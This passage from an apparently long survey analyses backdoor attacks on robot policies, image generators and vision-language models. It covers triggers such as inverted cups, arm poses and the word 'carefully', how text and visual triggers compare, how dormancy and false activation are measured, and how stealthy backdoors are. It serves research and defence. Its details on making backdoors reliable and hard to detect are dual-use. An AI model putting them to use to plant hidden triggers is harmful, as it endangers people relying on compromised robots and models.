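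FlowHijack's triggers are deliberately ordinary. Besides the inverted cup, An and colleagues suggest an open drawer, a potted plant, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. These wouldn't look suspicious to an observer, but they will also appear in clean use. Many people, for example, store cups upside down. When the trigger is an object's state, the attack partly depends on such ordinary occurrences, because the attacker selects clean training examples that already contain that state. The share of training examples that contain it would give a first estimate of how often a robot encounters the trigger, but the paper's main text doesn't report it.

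An and colleagues test whether the backdoor responds to the cup itself or to its orientation. On LIBERO-Goal, the failure rate was high when the cup was inverted and about 10% when it was upright or lying down. They conclude that the backdoor stays dormant during normal interaction. But their backdoored models failed only 2% to 6% of LIBERO-Goal episodes without the trigger, so some of the 10% could be false activations, or the extra cup might get in the way. Running an unattacked π0 with the same cups would help to separate these explanations. The test also doesn't cover inverted cups that nobody placed as a trigger.

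It is harder to judge whether a trigger based on the arm's starting pose would stay dormant in clean use. Guo and colleagues argue that the pose makes a reliable trigger because robots usually start from the same one, while lighting and camera angle vary. Their attacker is a maintenance technician who adjusts the arm before a task. If the normal pose is that consistent, the triggering pose should be rare. But the method selects for a pose close to the normal one so that nobody notices the change, and the closer it is, the more easily poor calibration or a knock could produce it by accident.

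The paper's main tests compare the normal pose with the triggering one, but don't map what happens at ordinary poses in between. An experiment on using the backdoor to prove that a model had trained on a particular dataset gives some evidence that the backdoor is selective. The researchers ranked a set of candidate poses by the model's response, and the true triggering pose came first in 97% of cases on average. However, the ranking doesn't show how strongly the model responded to the other poses, or whether those responses would have caused failures.

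Trigger words can also be common. DropVLA's default text trigger is "carefully" at the end of the instruction, and "now" worked about as well. People are especially likely to say "carefully" when they ask a robot to move something fragile, and this backdoor would make the robot drop it. Xu, Li and colleagues tested whether the attack worked with different wordings, but did not measure how often people would use such words in ordinary instructions.

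### Text triggers against visual triggers

Researchers seem to disagree about whether text or images make better triggers. Li and colleagues trained BackdoorVLA separately with the text trigger, the popcorn container and both. Averaged over three models and four LIBERO suites, attack success was 66.68% for text, 46.21% for the container and 58.40% for both. With DropVLA, however, Xu, Li and colleagues found that the visual trigger was more reliable and that adding text didn't help. An and colleagues also call these models "vision-dominant", citing preliminary studies and other researchers' work, but they don't compare attack success rates in their main text.

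Some of the disagreement disappears when the targets and poisoning rates are set side by side:

| Experiment | Target | Poisoning rate | Visual trigger | Text trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA, three models | Whole sequence | 4% | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal | Whole sequence | 4% | 5.3% | 100% |
| TabVLA in *AttackVLA*, OpenVLA | Open gripper | 4% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
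| TabVLA in *AttackVLA*, SpatialVLA | Open gripper | 4% | 73.8% | 95.0% |
| DropVLA, OpenVLA | Open gripper | 5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| DropVLA, OpenVLA | Open gripper | 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| DropVLA, OpenVLA | Open gripper | 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% |

For opening the gripper on OpenVLA, text and visual triggers both work almost every time at a poisoning rate of 4% or 5%. Li and colleagues measure success by counting episodes in which the arm stays static, while Xu, Li and colleagues count how often the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds, but neither paper shows a large advantage for either kind of trigger. TabVLA's lower average for visual triggers in *AttackVLA* comes mostly from SpatialVLA.

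In DropVLA, the visual trigger outperforms the text trigger only when very few demonstrations are poisoned. The text averages also obscure large differences between training runs. At 1.25% poisoning, the three runs averaged 66.67% with a standard deviation of 57.30 points, which is possible only if two runs were near 100% and one was near zero. At 0.31%, one run must have been above 90% and the other two near zero. The text backdoor therefore worked in some runs and hardly formed in others. Li and colleagues did not test text alone below 4%, so their results don't contradict this.

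The advantage of text for BackdoorVLA is harder to dismiss, because it holds in all 12 combinations of model and suite. The largest gap is on LIBERO-Goal, where tasks differ mainly in their goals. The model therefore has to use the instruction to decide what to do, and changing the instruction may select a different sequence of actions. But leaving out LIBERO-Goal only reduces the average gap from 20 points to 15.

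The visual triggers also differed. DropVLA's circle, once it appeared, stayed at the same place in every image, while BackdoorVLA's container was an object in the scene, which the arm could hide or the camera could see from a new angle. A text trigger lasts the whole episode because the instruction doesn't change. A long sequence needs a lasting signal, whereas opening the gripper needs one that marks the right moment. This could explain why text worked better for the long sequence and images for the gripper, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

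When Xu, Li and colleagues trained DropVLA on both triggers together, the model opened the gripper in 100% of test episodes with the circle alone and in 1% with the word alone. Timing may also explain this difference. In the poisoned demonstrations, the word was in the instruction from the start, while the circle appeared when the gripper was supposed to open, which made the circle the better cue. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained their image-editing model on a pair of triggers, the text accounted for nearly all of the effect.

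Text triggers may also generalise less well than visual ones. Xu, Li and colleagues took models fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial and tested them on LIBERO-Goal without further training. The visual trigger still worked in 96% of the episodes in which the robot lifted an object, while the text trigger worked in only 1 of 138. A test on unfamiliar instructions could therefore miss a text backdoor that works reliably on the instructions used in training.

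### Results on physical arms

The highest success rates for camera-based triggers come from simulation. DropVLA's success rate fell from nearly 100% in simulation to 20% in 200 trials on a Franka arm. However, the trials on the arm also used a different model and a different trigger, a blue cube that stayed still on the table while the camera's view of it shifted as the arm moved.

In simulated tests, moving the red circle from the corner to the centre of the image cut DropVLA's attack success from 99.5% to 0.5% for the model trained on the circle alone. Changing the circle's colour strength, shape or size made no difference. FlowHijack was less sensitive to position, and its attack success stayed at 95% or above when An and colleagues moved the inverted cup to two other places. Those results also come from simulation, although An and colleagues demonstrate the attack on a Franka arm as well.

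Li and colleagues' physical experiment used the same type of arm, with a blue cube and the "magic" marker as the triggers. They trained two backdoored models to put a piece of fried chicken either in a rubbish can or on a plate. The robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials. Because the attack doesn't succeed if the robot merely fails its original task, this result is good evidence that the backdoor can produce a chosen behaviour outside simulation. The same paper reports a 42.5% attack success rate for TMA, an adversarial patch that only has to make the task fail. If the unattacked robot failed about 40% of the time, the patch may have had almost no effect.

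Guo and colleagues had the strongest physical results, with at least 89.5% attack success in every combination of five tasks and five models on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm. Clean success fell by at most 3.7 points compared with unattacked models. A starting-pose trigger does not depend on the camera, which probably helps. On the same arm, BadVLA succeeded in 54% to 76% of trials, well below its results in simulation. Guo and colleagues ran this test to compare BadVLA with their own attack, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the decline fits what happened to DropVLA.

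Physical tests also make false activations harder to spot. BackdoorVLA's clean success rate on the Franka arm was 60%, so the robot failed 40% of the trials run without the trigger. Li and colleagues report no success rate for an unattacked model on that arm. When the attack has a chosen target, though, researchers can easily distinguish false activations from other failures by counting the clean trials in which the robot puts the chicken where the attacker wanted it instead of following the instruction.

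## How performance without the trigger is tested

Attack papers usually support the claim that a backdoor stays dormant by reporting an average score on inputs without the trigger. Image generators, vision-language models and robots each need different scores, and the average can hide different problems depending on which score is used.

### FID and CLIP score

To compute *FID* (Fréchet Inception Distance), the tester runs a large batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones through an image classifier, which turns every picture into a list of features. The tester then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each batch. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

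$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID rises when many pictures share a fault, such as blur, or when the set lacks variety. Its formula doesn't include the prompts, so if a backdoored model drew a cat for some prompts that asked for a dog, FID might hardly change as long as the cats looked real.

The *CLIP score* is the average similarity that CLIP measures between each picture and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. It would fall if many pictures showed the wrong animal, but it is less sensitive to anything the prompt doesn't mention, such as a small logo in a corner.

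Suppose a backdoored generator adds the attacker's logo to 0.1% of the pictures it makes without the trigger. A typical FID test uses 10,000 pictures, so about ten will have the logo. Those ten can shift the mean of any feature by only a thousandth of the difference between them and the rest, which is probably too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. Someone who knew the logo and searched the same 10,000 pictures for it would find all ten.

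CLIP tests often use fewer prompts than FID tests. If a backdoored model adds a logo to 0.1% of clean pictures, there is a 37% chance that a test with 1,000 prompts will produce no picture with the logo. If one picture had the logo and its score fell from 27 to 14, the average would fall by 0.013 points. Chen, Jeong and colleagues used 10,000 captions for FID in their attack on Stable Diffusion 3 but only 50 for the CLIP score on clean prompts. With 50 prompts, there is a 95% chance that a behaviour this rare would not appear at all. The unattacked model had a CLIP score of 15.03, and ten of the eleven backdoored versions scored higher, up to 15.72. There is no obvious reason why the attack would make pictures match their prompts better, so most of these differences are probably noise, but the results have no error bars to confirm this.

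LPIPS comes closer to testing whether a backdoor has side effects, because it compares the images that the original and backdoored models generate from the same prompt and starting noise. A low average means that the two models mostly generate similar images. A high average is harder to interpret, because the backdoored model's images may be different but just as good.

### Nine diffusion attacks under common conditions

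In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-ran nine attacks, some on a small model trained on CIFAR-10 and others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They computed FID and LPIPS using 10,000 generated pictures, and the CLIP score using 1,000 prompts. They also measured accuracy on clean prompts in two ways. GPT-4o turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains three dogs, and answered them from the picture. Separately, an image classifier checked whether the main object had the right label.

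The table gives the results on clean prompts for seven versions of the attacks on Stable Diffusion. PaaS adapts two methods for teaching a model about a personal object from a few photographs. BiBadDiff is the data-poisoning attack by Pan and colleagues. The CLIP scores and accuracies can be compared only between attacks whose triggers have the same effect.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, classifier |
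|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes cat | 17.67 | 0.18 | 27.3 | 83.0% | 49.2% |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 17.95 | 0.21 | 27.3 | 83.9% | 54.0% |
| PaaS, textual inversion | Dog becomes cat | 18.44 | 0.01 | 27.4 | 84.3% | 51.7% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Dog becomes cat | 19.25 | 0.17 | 27.0 | 83.4% | 52.4% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | Dog becomes cat | 38.25 | 0.59 | 24.4 | 70.9% | 48.5% |
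| BadT2I | Adds a patch | 21.34 | 0.31 | 25.6 | 84.5% | – |
| BiBadDiff | Adds a patch | 105.20 | 0.54 | 13.9 | 19.5% | – |

The DreamBooth version of PaaS clearly damaged the model. For dogs, its FID was about twice that of the other attacks, and GPT-4o found many more errors in its pictures. Yet its classifier score was 48.5%, almost the same as EvilEdit's, so a tester who relied on the classifier alone would have missed the damage. The classifier's low scores for every attack are also weak evidence about the backdoors because, as Lin and colleagues point out, its labels are often more specific than the objects in the prompts.

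Without the trigger, BiBadDiff did far worse than any other attack on Stable Diffusion. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because they used more complex prompts than Pan and colleagues, who had tested with a simple template, "A photo of a" followed by a class name, on a small classification dataset. If that is right, the original test covered too narrow a range of prompts to support a claim about ordinary use. But the benchmark doesn't include a model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data, so some or all of the damage could come from the training rather than the poison.

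The main results also have no row for an unattacked model, which matters because FID depends heavily on how the tester computes it. EvilEdit scored 17.67 here but at least 23.8 in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' comparison on the same version of Stable Diffusion. TrojDiff's FID on CIFAR-10 differs even more, from under 5 in the original paper to 19.71 in the benchmark. The benchmark used 10,000 pictures and the original test used 50,000. FID tends to be higher with fewer pictures, but the training or the sampler may also have differed. Without an unattacked model tested in the same way, readers can't tell how much of the 19.71 comes from the backdoor.

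Comparisons between attacks within the benchmark are safer. On CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion had an FID of 13.50, while InviBackdoor, whose trigger is a nearly invisible pattern in the noise, had 58.19. InviBackdoor's pictures were much worse than VillanDiffusion's, whatever the unattacked model would have scored. Lin and colleagues still describe the attacks in this group as generally performing well, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

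### Captions and answers

For vision-language models, testers usually report CIDEr for captions and accuracy for questions about images. CIDEr averages over images and depends partly on style, so a correct caption can score badly because it is longer than the human-written captions. Question accuracy averages over questions, most of which need only a short answer, so it doesn't cover refusals, tone or extra text at the end of a long reply.

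*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 poisoning attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three use triggers in the text, five use triggers in the image and four use both. The benchmark has five target behaviours:

- refusing the request;
- adding a fixed sentence to the answer;
- complying with a harmful request;
- calling a car a banana;
- describing the Mona Lisa whatever the picture shows.

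In the main tests, about 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

After this training, LLaVA's question accuracy fell from 76.7 to between 75.1 and 75.3, and Qwen's fell from 83.1 to between 81.5 and 81.9. Their caption scores, measured with CIDEr, rose from 106.1 to about 126 for LLaVA and from 37.6 to about 137 for Qwen. The baseline is the original model before any fine-tuning, and the scores rose because fine-tuning on 20,000 examples, some of them human captions, taught both models to write in the style that scores well on CIDEr, not because the backdoors made them better at describing pictures. The benchmark's researchers warn that the score can change for this reason. The rise could easily hide some damage from the backdoors, because we don't know how the models would have scored after clean fine-tuning alone.

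Some attacks failed and can substitute for the missing control. Two image triggers never made LLaVA refuse, although the training data included their poisoned examples. Those two models had question accuracies of 75.3 and 75.2, and a model whose text trigger worked every time had 75.2. The loss of about 1.5 points therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, not from a working backdoor.

*BackdoorVLM* also gives the rate of the target behaviour on inputs without the trigger, which few papers do. These are some of the results for the car backdoor in LLaVA, measured on questions about cars:

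| Attack | Trigger | Caption score | Question accuracy | "Banana" without the trigger | "Banana" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 106.1 | 76.7 | 0.0% | – |
| BadNets-T | Made-up word | 126.3 | 75.2 | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 125.6 | 75.2 | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| VL-Trojan | Patch and made-up word | 126.1 | 75.2 | 0.0% | 68.3% |
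| BadNets-I | Small patch of noise | 126.0 | 75.2 | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | 125.8 | 75.2 | 10.1% | 25.1% |

All five backdoored models have a question accuracy of 75.2, but two of them called a car a banana in more than 10% of answers with no trigger present. Those two apparently failed to link the behaviour to the trigger and learned to say "banana" some of the time instead. General question accuracy can't be used to detect this because few questions are about cars. If one question in 50 were about cars, getting 11.2% of those wrong would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, which is as large as the whole spread between LLaVA models in the main tests.

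The clean scores also missed a large change in how the models responded to harmful requests. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of these requests, judging by how its answers began. The models backdoored with any of the three text triggers complied with none unless the trigger was present, because the attacker's training data included examples of refusals. A customer who compared the original and backdoored models on ordinary questions wouldn't see this difference, and one who tested safety would prefer the backdoored model.

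The benchmark's researchers re-ran BadToken, an earlier attack whose training objective has two extra terms meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The results show why the choice of baseline matters. With refusal as the target, question accuracy was 65.6, compared with 72.4 for ordinary poisoned training of the same weights and 76.7 for the original LLaVA, so BadToken fell well short of preserving clean performance. But its caption score was 112.0, above the original's 106.1, so a paper that reported only caption scores could have presented the attack as harmless in clean use. The researchers used BadToken's own loss weights but the benchmark's common training settings, and better tuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

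### How large a loss a robot test can detect

A robot's success rate over a set of episodes doesn't capture rougher movements or near failures. It is also imprecise, because researchers can run far fewer episodes than they can test images in a captioning task.

Suppose a tester runs 500 episodes with the original model and 500 with the backdoored one, and both succeed about 95% of the time. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

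$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points either way. If the original succeeds in 95% of its episodes and the backdoored model in 94%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of almost 4 points to a gain of almost 2. A paper that reports "no degradation" from such a test has shown only that it detected none. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,650 episodes with each model.

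Many robot papers use smaller tests. Guo and colleagues' starting-pose attack lowered a physical arm's clean success rate by at most 3.7 points, but they ran 100 trials per task. At 95% success, the margin of error for the difference between two such rates is about 6 points, so one comparison could hide a larger loss or show a loss that isn't real. The results in *BadVLA* suggest roughly 60 episodes per suite, which would make the margin nearly 8 points.

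These margins cover only chance variation between test episodes. Results also vary when the same model is trained again with a different random seed, and comparing one backdoored model with one clean model can't separate that variation from the effect of the backdoor. It would be more useful to train several models of each kind and report the largest performance loss that the results don't rule out. Counting the target behaviour directly is more sensitive than comparing success rates, but a count of zero only sets an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs.

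### What papers on defences test

Researchers who develop defences (methods for detecting or removing backdoors) also have to test models without the trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and another third work during training. Most of the attacks in these papers use false labels and a visible trigger. The most common are *BadNets* and Blended, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. Only 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, which has tiny pictures of digits, or CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. About 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

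About 65% of the papers at AI conferences report attack success, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%. Omitting clean accuracy is sometimes justified, since a defence that only flags suspicious inputs may not change the model. Some papers report a "false positive rate", but in the review this measures how often a defence raises a false alarm, not a backdoor's false activation rate.

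The typical experiment tests dormancy in close to the easiest possible case. A coloured square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture almost never occurs by chance, so the clean test set contains no triggers and very few near-triggers. A backdoor can easily pass such a test, and the result is little evidence of whether backdoors triggered by a red mug, a common word or a person's voice would stay dormant in clean use. The review's figures describe what researchers have chosen to test, and this literature contains little evidence either way about whether backdoors stay dormant elsewhere.

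Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that defences can do more damage than backdoors. When they applied defences to CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor, average accuracy ranged from 82% with BadExpert to under 4% with AIBD. They used each method's default settings, and tuning might have helped. Most of the papers they reviewed don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. When they repeated one test ten times for each defence, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half, so a single run can easily mislead.

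### Stealth in inputs, features and parameters

Only nine of the 183 papers measure how stealthy their attacks are. Papers that do claim stealth often mean different things by it, and Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested whether those meanings agree. They studied ten attacks on image classifiers, using four datasets and three network designs, and looked for traces of the backdoor in three places:

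- in the input, by how much the trigger alters the picture;
- in the network's features, by how clearly triggered pictures separate from clean ones;
- in the parameters, by whether a few channels of the network carry the backdoor.

They ranked 76 backdoored versions of one network design by each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

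| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Features with features | +0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 |
| Input with features | −0.09 |
| Input with parameters | −0.28 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 |

Measures of a backdoor's visibility agree fairly well when they are taken at the same place, such as the input or the parameters. But how faint a trigger looks barely predicts how visible its effects are inside the network, and attacks with fainter triggers tend to leave slightly larger traces in the parameters.

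No attack was the stealthiest in all three of input, features and parameters. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in a picture, left the smallest trace in the input. Adap-Patch was the stealthiest in features and Grond in parameters. Grond was also the most balanced, but it ranked only near the middle in its worst category. Abad and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, had earlier described Grond as stealthy in all three.

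A backdoor can also leave few traces because it often fails. Adap-Patch, which ranked first on features, succeeded on only 30% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures at a poisoning rate of 5%. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking without the versions that succeeded less than 80% of the time, and the same three attacks came first. But Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one version left, so their positions are uncertain.

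The study covers only image classifiers. Its parameter measures depend on the channels of convolutional networks, and the researchers didn't apply them even to the transformer they tested. The rankings therefore may not hold for diffusion models, VLMs or robot policies.

This kind of stealth is also separate from dormancy, because all three sets of measures concern the trigger and its traces, not the model's behavior without it. WaNet, which bends the picture slightly, has one of the least visible triggers in the study. On CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, it worked on 99.8% of triggered pictures but lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8%. With 10,000 test pictures, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.3 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that something was wrong with the model.

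## Activation by things that resemble the trigger

The *false activation rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. It can vary greatly between tests of the same model because it depends heavily on how many of the inputs are *near-triggers*, which resemble the trigger or contain part of it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) measured the rate with ordinary clothing and accessories in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.

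In one experiment, networks learned to recognise ten volunteers from photographs of their faces. In a quarter of the training photographs, the volunteers wore the trigger object and the label named a person of the attacker's choice. The two standard scores for a backdoor are the network's accuracy on test photographs without the trigger and the share of test photographs with the trigger that get the attacker's label. With sunglasses as the trigger, a network called VGG16 scored 100% on both. With a bandana, it scored 100% and 98%.

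The researchers then photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among the worst. The same accessories falsely activated the sunglasses backdoor 20% of the time on average, but 14 of 15 new pairs of sunglasses never activated it.

The reason was that three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary training photographs. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and trained new networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average activation rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

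Removing three people also left the networks with less clean data and only seven faces to tell apart. The researchers didn't test how much these changes mattered by removing three people without glasses instead. The changes can hardly explain a jump from 0% to 100% for most of the sunglasses, but they may have contributed to the rise for hats and scarves, which have little in common with eyeglasses.

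### Why a model learns a region

Training on poisoned data minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(f(x'_j),y_t),$$

where the $x_i$ are clean photographs with their correct labels $y_i$, the $x'_j$ are photographs with the trigger, and $y_t$ is the target label. A photograph that belongs to neither group adds nothing to the loss. Its label depends on where training happens to put the boundary between the two groups.

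Suppose the network scores each face from 0 to 1 by how closely the area around the eyes matches the trigger sunglasses. The triggered photographs score 1, bare faces score up to 0.1, and a new pair of sunglasses scores 0.8. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1 fits the training data. A simple linear classifier, trained for long enough, puts the threshold about halfway, at 0.55, so the new sunglasses activate the backdoor. If the clean training data also include people whose eyeglasses score 0.7, the halfway point moves to 0.85, and the new sunglasses no longer activate it.

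Real networks use many features at once, and clean examples limit the region that activates the backdoor only along the features they cover. Photographs of people in eyeglasses train the network not to assign the attacker's label to glasses alone, but they contain no information about scarves. This would explain why a scarf could be more likely than another pair of sunglasses to activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested the same idea on the bandana trigger by adding correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas. This greatly reduced false activation by the 26 accessories but didn't eliminate it.

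An attacker can't make a backdoor respond to only one exact image of a physical trigger, because the trigger never looks exactly the same twice. In one experiment, researchers poisoned the training data by pasting pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto faces, and real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoors about as reliably as the pasted ones. A network that responds to a trigger despite such differences will also tend to respond to objects that resemble it.

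Sometimes the region is centred on something other than the trigger. Earrings made a poor trigger because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. With earrings as the trigger, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 92% for VGG16 and 63% for DenseNet, and many of the misclassified photographs were given the attacker's label. Wenger and colleagues believe that the networks linked this label to facial features in the poisoned photographs instead of to the earrings. Something similar may have happened to the LLaVA models in *BackdoorVLM* that called cars bananas without any trigger.

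### Scenes with and without the trigger

Clean data near the trigger also made a large difference in *BEAT*, the study of simulated household agents that use a VLM to see and plan. In one benchmark, the trigger was a kitchen knife, which the attacker wanted the agent to pick up and put on the sofa. In the other, it was a vase, which the attacker wanted the agent to drop on the floor.

Ordinary fine-tuning used two sets of demonstrations. In the normal demonstrations, an agent completed household tasks in scenes without the trigger object. The attack demonstrations started when the object came into view and covered fewer scenes (6 versus 11 for the knife, 12 versus 41 for the vase). A model could therefore partly tell the sets apart by the room or the stage of the task, without learning to recognise the object.

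To remove these other cues, the researchers replayed the same actions in the same scene without the object, producing pairs of pictures that differed only in the trigger. They then trained the model further to prefer the attacker's action when the trigger was present and a normal action when it was absent. GPT-4o received only ordinary fine-tuning, because OpenAI's service didn't support this preference training with images.

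| Model | Trigger | Clean success, no backdoor | Clean success, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean success, with pairs | False activation, ordinary fine-tuning | False activation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Knife | 17% | 10% | 18% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Vase | 32% | 17% | 34% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | Knife | 19% | 11% | 23% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | Vase | 24% | 16% | 26% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
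| GPT-4o | Knife | 27% | 23% | – | 10.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | Vase | 36% | 14% | – | 19.5% | – |

In the four settings that used pairs, the false activation rate fell to 0.0% and attack success rose from 40–69% to 59–81%. The pairs therefore taught the model to recognise the object, not just to be more cautious.

A model with a false activation rate of 0.0% can still fail at normal tasks. When the researchers trained Qwen2-VL on the pairs without the ordinary fine-tuning first, the knife backdoor again had no false activations, but the agent completed only 3% or 4% of its normal tasks.

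*BEAT* measures false activation by the agent's written reasoning, such as a statement that there is a knife in the room, rather than by its actions. This is a weakness because the measure counts an agent that mentions a knife but carries on cleaning, and misses one that starts the attacker's plan without explaining itself. *BEAT* measures attack success differently, by where the object ends up.

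The number of trials is also unclear. Each benchmark has 100 test scenarios without the trigger, but 81.3%, 22.5% and 19.5% of 100 aren't whole numbers of scenarios. The researchers may have left out some runs or repeated others.

Even with the pairs, the backdoor responded to more than the exact objects used in training. In some of the examples, partly hidden vases and vases of different shapes activated it. In a separate test, the researchers put knives in unlikely places such as gardens and bathrooms, and the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time. This wider activation helps the attacker. However, the false activation tests don't single out scenes with similar objects, such as a jug or a spoon, so they can't show whether the agents would mistake one of these for the trigger.

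### What zero false activations can rule out

If a backdoor activates falsely with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no false activations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Each 0.0% in *BEAT* comes from 100 trials, so at 95% confidence it is compatible with a false activation rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a household robot that did 20 tasks a day would start the attacker's plan about four times a week.

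With only 40 scenarios, the smallest number that could produce a rate of 22.5%, the limit would rise to about 7%. The knife scenarios took place in only 18 scenes. If false activation depends mainly on what is in the room, the 100 scenarios are closer to 18 independent trials, and the limit is about 15%.

Ruling out a false activation rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no false activations, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Even then, the result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the scenes a robot encounters contain a lookalike, which activates the backdoor half the time, and nothing else activates it. The overall false activation rate is then 0.5%, and a test on 100 random scenes has a 61% chance of producing no false activations. A test on 100 scenes with lookalikes would produce about 50.

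### Descriptions with a part missing

Chen and colleagues tested near-triggers more systematically in their work on SemBD, the text-to-image attack triggered by any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden or yard. They took prompts that described the whole scene and removed or replaced parts of it, then tested 100 prompts of each type on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

| Change to the description | Example | False activation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False activation, SDXL |
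|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | A butterfly flies off in the yard | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | A cat is with a butterfly in the yard | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | A cat moves across the yard | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No garden | A cat chases a butterfly | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | A cat is in the yard | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| One part replaced | A dog chases a butterfly in the yard | 6.2% | 8.0% |
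| Unrelated | People watch a kite at the beach | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who asked SDXL for a cat chasing a butterfly, without mentioning a garden, would get the attacker's picture 30% of the time. A test with unrelated prompts would miss this. Rates such as 17.8% can't come from 100 single pictures, so the number of trials is uncertain here too.

Chen and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how similar each type of prompt was to the full description. They observe that less similar prompts generally activated the backdoor less often, but the exceptions are large. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompts without a butterfly, without a garden and with two parts missing had almost the same average similarity (0.72, 0.73 and 0.72), but their false activation rates were 3.0%, 17.8% and 0.0%. A tester therefore can't find the worst near-triggers just by picking the prompts with the highest similarity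 scores.

The researchers offer a mathematical reason why paraphrases work. If the encodings of two prompts are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, then the keys that the model computes from them satisfy

$$\lVert K(y) - K(y') \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W_k \rVert,$$

and the same holds for the values. An edit that changes the response to one prompt must therefore change the response to its close neighbours in nearly the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trigger region is local. But the inequality only limits how much the responses to nearby prompts can differ. It doesn't require distant prompts to get a different response, so it can't show where the region ends.

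The clean examples largely determined whether text resembling the trigger activated the backdoor. Without the term that preserves the normal response to fragments of the trigger sentences, such fragments activated the backdoor 77.8% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.9% in SDXL. With the term, the rates were 3.0% and 5.7%. Doubling the term's weight from the chosen value raised false activation in SDXL to 10.0% and lowered attack success to 84.7%.

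Chen and colleagues appear to have measured these rates on the kind of fragments they had used to make the edit. The new prompts in the table with one part missing activated the backdoor more often, on average 10.6% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3% in SDXL. Some of the difference may be because the fragments were often shorter. But a test that reuses the attacker's clean examples is likely to make the region look smaller than it is.

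### Questions that match the picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an even more abstract trigger. Its attack, BadSem, makes a VLM answer with a fixed word, such as "bomb", when the question doesn't match the picture. A question about a red curtain activates the backdoor if the curtain is white, but not if it is red. Since the same words appear in triggered and clean inputs, the obvious near-trigger is a question about a colour or object that is in the picture.

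The researchers tested four models on two datasets, using 1,500 matching colour questions and more than 3,400 matching object questions from each. They poisoned some models by changing the pictures and others by changing the questions. This gave 16 results for objects and 16 for colours.

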